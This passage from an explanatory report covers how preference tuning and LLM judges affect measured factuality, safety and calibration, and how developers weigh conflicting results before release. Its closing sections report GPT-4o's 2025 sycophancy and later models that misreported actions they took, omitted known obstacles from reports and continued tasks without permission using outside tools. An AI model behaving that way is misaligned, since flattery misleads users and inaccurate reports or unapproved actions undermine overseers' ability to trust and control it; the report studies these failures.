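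A check on a second model, Qwen2, left out PPO and supports only part of this. DPO answered 42% of the harmful requests in each unfamiliar set, while KTO answered 17% and 16%, reversing DPO's lead over KTO on safety. For factuality, the Qwen2 results include only the gap between familiar and unfamiliar prompts, which was most favourable for the SFT model, so they don't confirm that DPO or KTO makes answers more factual than SFT does.

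### How much the factuality scores can bear

On AlpacaEval, the ranking of the six methods by factuality is almost the reverse of their ranking by conciseness, with a rank correlation of −0.94. Janiak and colleagues define factuality as the accuracy and completeness of an answer, so longer answers may have scored higher because they were more accurate or only because they were more complete.

The judge's instructions add to the doubt. Their description of factuality mentions correct answers and factual errors but not completeness, so it is unclear how much completeness counted. They also include a worked example about the origin of the word "dish". One answer traces it to "digest", and the other says it was a Proto-Slavic word for grass. The example rates the grass answer as more factual, although both are wrong, since the English word comes from the Latin *discus*. The example was probably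 translated from a Slavic language in which it made sense, but in English it shows the judge a false answer rated above a shorter, less assertive one.

The summarisation test is a partial check on the judge's scores because it used a separate classifier to look for claims that the original post didn't support. DPO, KTO, PPO and ORPO all scored between 80.5% and 81.2%, so DPO and KTO no longer had a lead. The SFT score is 80.7% in one of the paper's tables and 75.8% in another, and the lower figure looks like a copying error. Best-of-16 scored highest at 88.3%, but its summaries were by far the least concise, and a summary that repeats more of the post is easier to support. Staying faithful to a text is a different skill from recalling facts, so this result doesn't refute the judge's scores, but it means that only those scores show an advantage for DPO and KTO.

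To test the judge, three expert annotators labelled answers to 160 prompts. They agreed with it 77.6% of the time on factuality, 63.2% on conciseness and 98.4% on whether a harmful request had been answered. These figures need to be corrected for chance. If the annotators and the judge each marked three quarters of the answers as better or equal, they would agree 62.5% of the time even if they labelled at random. Agreement of 63.2% would then be barely better than chance, and 77.6% would be moderate agreement.

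The answers in this check also came from four other models, including the judge itself, rather than from the six methods under comparison, so the check can't show whether the judge overrated DPO's long answers in particular. Random errors at a rate of 22.4% would shrink a true 10-point difference between methods to about 5.5 points, but errors that favour long answers could create a difference where none exists.

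Other judges were no more consistent about conciseness. On samples of the tuned models' answers, pairs of judges agreed between 35% and 65% of the time. Counting words would have been easier and more reliable, and would have measured how much longer DPO's answers were.

Janiak and colleagues don't measure calibration, but they use it to explain why factuality hardly changed when the temperature rose from 0.1 to 1.0. They attribute this to overconfidence after preference tuning, which leaves temperature with little to change. But overconfidence from preference tuning can't explain why the SFT model's factuality also hardly changed, falling from 62.0% to 60.5% on AlpacaEval and staying at 75.8% on the multi-step requests. The study also tests robustness only to new subject matter, not to rewording or pressure from users.

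### One judge for every quality

Janiak and colleagues had the judge rate all the qualities in a single reply. This can cause a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises the rating for each quality, as may have happened in the experiment by Feuer and colleagues.

A simple model shows how a halo can hide a loss. Suppose a judge's factuality score depends partly on real factuality and partly on its overall impression:

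$$\Delta_{\text{score}} = (1-h)\,\Delta_{\text{factuality}} + h\,\Delta_{\text{impression}}$$

Here each $\Delta$ is a change between two checkpoints, and $h$ is the weight of the impression. If tuning lowers real factuality by 2 points and improves the impression by 10, and $h$ is 0.3, the factuality score rises by 1.6 points. The evaluator sees gains in both style and factuality and concludes there was no trade-off.

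Telling the judge to treat each criterion independently, as this study did, may not be enough to prevent halo effects. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) instead has the judge consider one criterion at a time in its main runs, following earlier research that recommends this as a defence. This takes more work, because ten criteria need ten judgments.

The danger is easy to exaggerate, though. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared LLM judges with human raters on two sets of school essays, allowing for the tendency of good essays to be good in several ways. On one set, the median halo was 0.19 for the LLM judges, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other, it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. No LLM judge had a larger halo than the worse human rater on either set. But the size of a halo depended heavily on the statistical method, so the figures can't be compared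 with those from other studies. In Janiak's results, conciseness fell as factuality rose, so the judge was not simply repeating one overall impression in every score.

An evaluator can test for a halo with the kinds of alteration Feuer and colleagues used. Changing one fact per answer should lower only the factuality score, and making the wording duller should leave that score unchanged. It is better still to replace ratings with other measures where they exist, using an answer key for facts, a word count for length, and a formula for calibration. Qualities that still need ratings should be rated on the same scale throughout, since Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that changing the scale alone could shift measured bias by up to 0.93 points in ratings of sentiment and toxicity.

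### An earlier study of trustworthiness

Li and colleagues, whose TruthfulQA result came up in the first section, measured five qualities before and after SFT, and again after PPO or DPO. They used three Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and Llama 7B. They trained the models on Anthropic's collection of conversations in which people had marked the more helpful or more harmless of two replies. SFT trained each model to imitate the preferred replies, and PPO and DPO each started from the resulting checkpoint. Most of the tests came from DecodingTrust.

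| Quality | Test | Average change from the base model | Stage most responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | Recognising that an act is wrong | Improved by 31% | SFT, then PPO or DPO |
| Truthfulness | Choosing the true answer on TruthfulQA | Fell by 25% | SFT |
| Stereotypical bias | Agreeing with stereotypes | Rose by 150% | SFT |
| Privacy leakage | Repeating private details on request | Rose by 12% | PPO or DPO |
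| Toxicity | Continuing unpleasant sentences | Negligible | None |

The changes appear to be relative, not in percentage points. For example, the share of wrong acts that the models failed to detect fell from 56.8% to 38.3% after PPO and to 40.3% after DPO, an average reduction of 31%.

The ethics gain and the bias loss may both come from a greater tendency to answer "yes". Both tests asked the model to choose between yes and no. The ethics test described only wrong acts and asked whether each was morally wrong, so "yes" was always correct. The bias test asked whether the model agreed with each of 1,152 stereotyped statements, so every "yes" counted as biased. A model that only learned to say "yes" more often would therefore improve on ethics and get worse on bias, without any change in its moral judgment or prejudices. Li and colleagues suggest that the bias result reflects a tendency to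 agree with users, but they treat the ethics result as a real improvement. Adding harmless acts to the ethics test and fair statements to the bias test would show how much of each change comes from a general preference for "yes".

The privacy test has a similar ambiguity. For example, the user gives the model several people's phone numbers, tells it to keep them private, and then asks for one. Preference tuning increased leakage, probably because it rewards complying with the latest request. The model does fail to follow the earlier instruction, but this doesn't show that it would reveal personal data from its training.

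SFT and preference tuning can change toxicity in opposite directions. An automatic detector rated 5.7% of the preferred training replies and 8.6% of the rejected ones as highly toxic. With SFT, models learned to imitate the preferred replies, including the toxic ones, and toxicity rose slightly. With PPO and DPO, they learned from the contrast between preferred and rejected replies, and toxicity fell again.

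Like Janiak and colleagues, the team did not measure calibration, but found that the models' output became more predictable at each stage. They computed perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns its own words higher probability. Llama 7B's perplexity fell from 6.38 to 6.10 after SFT, then to 5.72 after PPO or 5.94 after DPO. This is consistent with the sharpening described earlier, which also began with SFT. Lower perplexity doesn't establish overconfidence, because it is calculated without checking whether the text is true.

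To find the causes, Li and colleagues estimated how much each training example had contributed to the observed changes in a model. Their method approximates the effect of giving an example more weight in training. They propose removing the most harmful examples, but did not test this by retraining the models without them.

### Why the studies point in different directions on factuality

Li and colleagues found that truthfulness fell after RLHF, whereas Janiak and colleagues found that factuality rose after DPO. Much of the conflict arises because the studies started measuring at different stages. Most of the loss in Li and colleagues' study occurred during SFT, and Janiak and colleagues began measuring only after that stage. DPO could raise factuality above the SFT level and still leave it below that of the base model.

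The tests also reward different behaviour, so a model could easily get better at one and worse at the other. On TruthfulQA, Li and colleagues had the model pick the right answer from four or five options and repeat it, so a model can lose points for picking a misconception or for failing to repeat an option cleanly. In one example printed in the paper, the model gives the number of one option with the text of another, which makes even the grade debatable. Janiak's judge compared free-form answers with a reference, which gives credit for detail and does not specifically target misconceptions.

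Differences in the preference data may also explain the disagreement. Annotators of Anthropic's conversations chose helpful and harmless replies, and a helpful-sounding reply can repeat a popular myth. Janiak and colleagues used a different collection of general instructions, and their safety data also rewarded refusing harmful requests. Labels can have a large effect, as Chaduvula and colleagues found when they reversed the pairs that ranked a false answer above a true one. Model size is a less likely explanation, since both studies included a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

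A fairly small experiment could separate these explanations. It would test Janiak's SFT, PPO and DPO checkpoints and the LLaMA-7B base model on TruthfulQA, and use the same judge to score Li's checkpoints on the AlpacaEval requests. If DPO still improved Janiak's models on TruthfulQA, the training data would be the most likely reason for the difference. If DPO helped only under the judge, the apparent gain in factuality would probably come more from longer and more complete answers.

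## Deciding whether the tuned model is better when results disagree

In an invented example, a developer tunes an SFT checkpoint on preference pairs and tests both versions. The tuned model wins 58% of comparisons with the checkpoint on 805 prompts, but ECE rises from 0.06 to 0.17, claim precision in long answers falls from 84% to 81%, and worst-wording accuracy falls from 62% to 60%. Whether the tuned model is better depends on which of these changes are real and how large a loss on each measure the developer will accept for the higher win rate.

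### Acceptable losses

The developer should write down the largest acceptable loss on each quality before running the tests, because anyone who has just seen a 58% win rate can easily decide that a 3-point loss in precision doesn't matter. Medical researchers follow the same rule in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than the standard one by more than a margin fixed beforehand.

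The margin should reflect what users would notice or be harmed by. If a typical answer contains 20 claims, a 2-point fall in precision adds two false claims to every five answers. Suppose the developer decides that its readers should tolerate no more than this, allows worst-wording accuracy to fall by up to 5 points and ECE to rise by up to 0.03, and requires a win rate above 50%. A developer of a medical reference tool would probably choose a tighter margin for precision and care less about win rate.

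Evaluators must then compare the margin with the whole confidence interval, because the estimate alone may be off by several points. The tuned model passes on a quality if the interval lies entirely inside the margin and fails if it lies entirely outside. If the interval includes the margin, the test is inconclusive.

| Quality | Test size | Change | 95% interval | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
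| Win rate | 805 prompts | 58% against SFT | 54.6% to 61.4% | Above 50% | Passes |
| ECE | 1,000 questions | +0.11 | +0.09 to +0.13 | +0.03 | Fails |
| Claim precision | 200 long answers | −3.0 points | −5.8 to −0.2 | −2 points | Undecided |
| Worst-wording accuracy | 1,000 questions, five wordings each | −2.0 points | −4.1 to +0.1 | −5 points | Passes |

All the intervals for losses come from paired differences. For precision, the unit is the answer rather than the claim, because claims in one answer tend to be right or wrong together. If the difference between the two checkpoints' precision has a standard deviation of 20 points across the 200 prompts, the standard error is $20/\sqrt{200}$, or 1.4 points. Treating the about 4,000 claims in the 200 answers as independent would understate it as 0.85 points.

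The precision test used too few answers for its margin. Even with no measured loss, the interval would have extended down to −2.8 and the result would have been undecided. The developer could have calculated beforehand that a model with no true loss needs about 785 answers to have an 80% chance of passing. It can now collect more answers or count an undecided result as a failure. Counting it as a failure seems the safer default when the SFT checkpoint is available as a fallback.

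The worst-wording result passes even though its interval barely includes zero. With a margin of 3 points it would have been undecided, because the true loss could be as large as 4.1 points. "No significant loss" is therefore a poor reason to release a model, since a small enough test won't show a significant loss for any model.

### Testing several qualities at once

If tuning changed nothing, four independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one false alarm 19% of the time ($1 - 0.95^4$). Holm's method corrects for this. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares them in turn with 0.05/4, 0.05/3, 0.05/2 and 0.05, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

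In the invented case, the p-values for win rate and ECE are both below 0.0001. The p-value for precision is 0.034, which would be significant if tested alone but exceeds 0.025, so the procedure stops there. Worst-wording accuracy has a p-value of 0.068. At these sample sizes, the developer can say that tuning raised the win rate and worsened calibration, but not that it lowered precision or robustness.

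If larger samples of 800 long answers and 3,000 reworded questions gave the same estimates, all four changes would be established. The interval for worst-wording accuracy would run from −3.2 to −0.8, so the loss would be real but still acceptable.

The correction applies to claims that a quality has changed, but isn't needed for a rule that releases a model only if every quality passes. A model whose true loss on one quality exceeds the margin has at most about a 2.5% chance of passing that test, and adding other tests can't raise its chance of release. However, requiring a pass on every test makes good models fail more often. If a good model has an 80% chance of passing each of four independent tests, it passes all four only 41% of the time. Raising each chance to 95% brings that to 81%, but requires larger samples.

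### How many questions a test needs

The number of questions needed to detect a drop in accuracy depends on the size of the drop and on how many answers change in either direction. Let $\delta$ be the drop and $d$ the share of questions on which one checkpoint is right and the other wrong. For a two-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of detecting the drop, the number is approximately:

$$n = \frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d-\delta^2}\big)^2}{\delta^2}$$

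If 12% of answers change and accuracy falls by 3 points, 7.5% of questions go from right to wrong and 4.5% from wrong to right. Detecting the drop takes about 1,040 questions.

| Drop in accuracy | 6% of answers change | 12% change | 20% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4,710 | 9,420 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 1,180 | 2,350 | 3,920 |
| 3 points | 520 | 1,040 | 1,740 |
| 5 points | 190 | 370 | 630 |

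Detecting a drop half as large takes roughly four times as many questions. The worst-wording test in the invented case had 1,000 questions, and 12% of them changed. If the true loss is 2 points, a test of that size detects it only about 45% of the time. A pilot run on a few hundred questions gives a usable estimate of $d$.

### Questions that went from right to wrong

The 2-point fall in worst-wording accuracy is a net change. For example, 70 of the 1,000 questions might have gone from right in every wording to wrong in at least one, while 50 went the other way. Tuning would then have lost 11% of the 620 questions that the SFT checkpoint got right in every wording. A different tuned model could lose 220 and gain 200 for the same net change, and its users would see far more errors on questions that the SFT checkpoint got right.

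Some answers would change between runs even without tuning, and testing the SFT checkpoint twice shows how many. If 70 questions go from right to wrong after tuning, and 30 do so between two runs of the SFT checkpoint, tuning probably accounts for about 40 of the 70.

Someone should also read the 70 questions. If 25 of them are about drug doses, the developer may well refuse to release the model even though it passed its robustness threshold. A question that the SFT checkpoint got right and the tuned model gets wrong with 95% confidence is about the worst outcome for a user, and with an ECE of 0.17 there may be many of these.

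### Ways of combining the results

Suppose the developer in this invented example has saved two more checkpoints, one from earlier in the same run and one from a second run with a different learning rate.

| Checkpoint | Win rate against SFT | ECE | Claim precision | Worst-wording accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 50 | 0.06 | 84 | 62 |
| Early | 55 | 0.08 | 83 | 62 |
| Second run | 54 | 0.10 | 82 | 61 |
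| Final | 58 | 0.17 | 81 | 60 |

A weighted sum gives each checkpoint a single score. ECE must first be converted to a score that rises with quality, such as $100\times(1-\mathrm{ECE})$, which gives the SFT checkpoint 94 and the final one 83. The second column below weights all four qualities equally. The third gives win rate 70% of the weight and the others 10% each. The fourth keeps those weights but stretches the calibration scale so that an ECE of 0 scores 100 and 0.20 scores 0.

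| Checkpoint | Equal weights | 70% on win rate | 70% on win rate, stretched ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 72.5 | 59.0 | 56.6 |
| Early | 73.0 | 62.2 | 59.0 |
| Second run | 71.8 | 61.1 | 57.1 |
| Final | 70.5 | 63.0 | 56.2 |

The final checkpoint ranks last when all metrics are weighted equally and first when win rate gets 70% of the weight. If the 70% weighting is kept and only the calibration scale changes, it ranks last again. Both scales are defensible, so a developer can get almost any ranking from these results without changing the measurements.

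A weighted sum also lets a large enough gain in one quality offset any loss in another. With 70% of the weight on win rate, one extra point of win rate makes up for seven lost points of precision. Tsai and colleagues cite a study in which a model that always gave the same crafted reply reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2. A checkpoint with that win rate against the SFT model and zero on everything else would score 60.6, above the SFT checkpoint's 59.0.

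Minimum thresholds prevent this, because they rule out any model that fails one of them, whatever its win rate. The final checkpoint fails on calibration. The early checkpoint's estimates are all within the limits, although the developer would need many more long answers to be sure about precision. The drawback of thresholds is that they treat nearly identical results differently. A model with an ECE of 0.089 passes and one with 0.091 fails, even though the difference doesn't matter to users and is smaller than the error of most tests.

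The third approach is to keep the Pareto set, which excludes any checkpoint if another is at least as good on every quality and better on at least one. Here the early checkpoint beats the one from the second run on all four measures, so the latter can be discarded however the measures are weighted. The SFT, early and final checkpoints remain, and the Pareto set doesn't help to choose among them. It also becomes less useful as the number of qualities grows, because almost every checkpoint is best at something, if only by luck.

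It is probably most sensible to apply the thresholds first, then discard any remaining checkpoint that another dominates, and then pick the one with the highest win rate from those left. That would favour the early checkpoint here. If a model fails only on calibration, the developer can try one of the repairs described earlier, such as temperature scaling, and retest the model on new questions.

### Choosing a checkpoint by its peak

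In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, Najafi and Fyshe (2025) show how much the choice of checkpoint matters with real models. They compared DPO with their method, MMPO, which raises the combined probability of the two answers in a pair while giving more weight to the preferred one. They trained each model for five passes over the data at three values of $\beta$. Accuracy is the average over ten multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. Win rate is length-controlled, measured against each model's own SFT checkpoint, and averaged over two LLM judges.

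| Model and method | Most accurate checkpoint: accuracy / win rate | Most preferred checkpoint: accuracy / win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M, MMPO | 36.6 / 66.5 | 36.5 / 67.5 |
| SmolLM2 360M, DPO | 36.6 / 57.1 | 35.0 / 71.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMPO | 46.7 / 64.0 | 43.9 / 67.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, DPO | 47.7 / 46.6 | 43.7 / 51.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, MMPO | 56.4 / 57.1 | 54.8 / 63.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 59.2 / 64.0 | 57.4 / 64.5 |

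For Llama 3 8B with DPO, choosing the most accurate checkpoint lowers win rate by half a point and raises accuracy by 1.8 points. Half a point is well within the sampling error of a win rate from 805 prompts, so the choice is easy. For the 360M model with DPO, a 1.6-point gain in accuracy comes with a drop of almost 15 points in win rate, so no fixed rule for how much win rate to give up per point of accuracy would suit both models.

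For the 360M model, the choice of checkpoint also decides which method looks better. DPO has the higher win rate when each method is represented by its most preferred checkpoint, but MMPO does when each is represented by its most accurate one. At 8B the choice doesn't change the result, because both DPO checkpoints beat both MMPO checkpoints on win rate and accuracy. Najafi and Fyshe trained the 8B models with LoRA and a low-precision optimiser to save memory, so full training might give different results.

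They also tried to choose $\beta$ using a measure that is easier to compute, the share of held-out pairs in which the model scored the preferred answer higher. This share was highest at the smallest value, 0.01, for every model. But with DPO on Llama 3.2 1B, the win rate at that setting fell from about 45% to 12% over the five passes, while a $\beta$ of 0.05 reached 51%. The model's accuracy at ranking other people's answers was a poor guide to the quality of its own.

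A method's peak score somewhat overstates its performance. Three values of $\beta$ and five passes give 15 checkpoints to choose from. If all 15 had a true win rate of 60% and independent errors, the best would measure about 63% by luck. The real inflation is smaller because the checkpoints were tested on the same prompts, so their errors are not independent. A developer should still run the chosen checkpoint on fresh prompts before quoting its scores. The study measured accuracy on multiple-choice tests but not calibration or the truth of written claims, so the checkpoint at either peak could be worse on both.

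### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI faced this kind of conflict when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update went out on 24 and 25 April 2025 and made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to roll back the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline evaluations of a new model, including those of its behaviour, "generally looked good". The small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests also seemed to like it. However, some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, which OpenAI's release process did not test for. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the evaluation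 and A/B test results and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The user comparisons were not fully independent of training. One of the update's changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B tests also relied partly on those ratings. If users rate agreement highly, training on their ratings makes the model agree more, and the same preference then makes it look better in the A/B tests. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, which is a good reason to run the full set of tests on the model with all the changes combined.

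Neither thresholds fixed in advance nor a more careful weighting of the existing results would have caught the sycophancy, because no one had a score that measured it. This is the best argument for letting human testers block a release on a vague suspicion, at least until someone has built a test for what they suspect.

OpenAI had mostly used its existing hallucination and deception tests to track progress, and they could not block a launch. It then committed to treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking one, even if the evidence is qualitative or A/B tests look good. It also added sycophancy tests, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional early-access phase for some releases. The post-mortem contains no scores, so outsiders can't tell how large the users' preference was or how strong the testers' objections were.

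### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI made the opposite decision and scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in an interview that it had regressed in two areas. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

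This looks like a minimum threshold, since gains in capability did not make up for losses in alignment. OpenAI has published system cards, its reports on safety testing, for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2, but apparently none for GPT-6.1 Astra. There are no public scores or margins of error for the two regressions, and no public statement of what the threshold was or whether OpenAI had set it beforehand. OpenAI had said that it strengthened its alignment thresholds during a two-week pause in some of its training that summer, but that account gave no values. It is also not public which stage of training caused the regressions, so the case is not evidence that preference tuning caused them. Jain's account concerns the model's conduct as an agent and doesn't establish whether calibration or accuracy on factual questions got better or worse.

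OpenAI published the system card for its next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the card as showing that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That is also a failure to report honestly, and OpenAI released the model anyway. The decline may have been much smaller than GPT-6.1 Astra's, or OpenAI may consider an omission less serious than a false report. Without the scores and thresholds for both models, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI applied the same standard to each.
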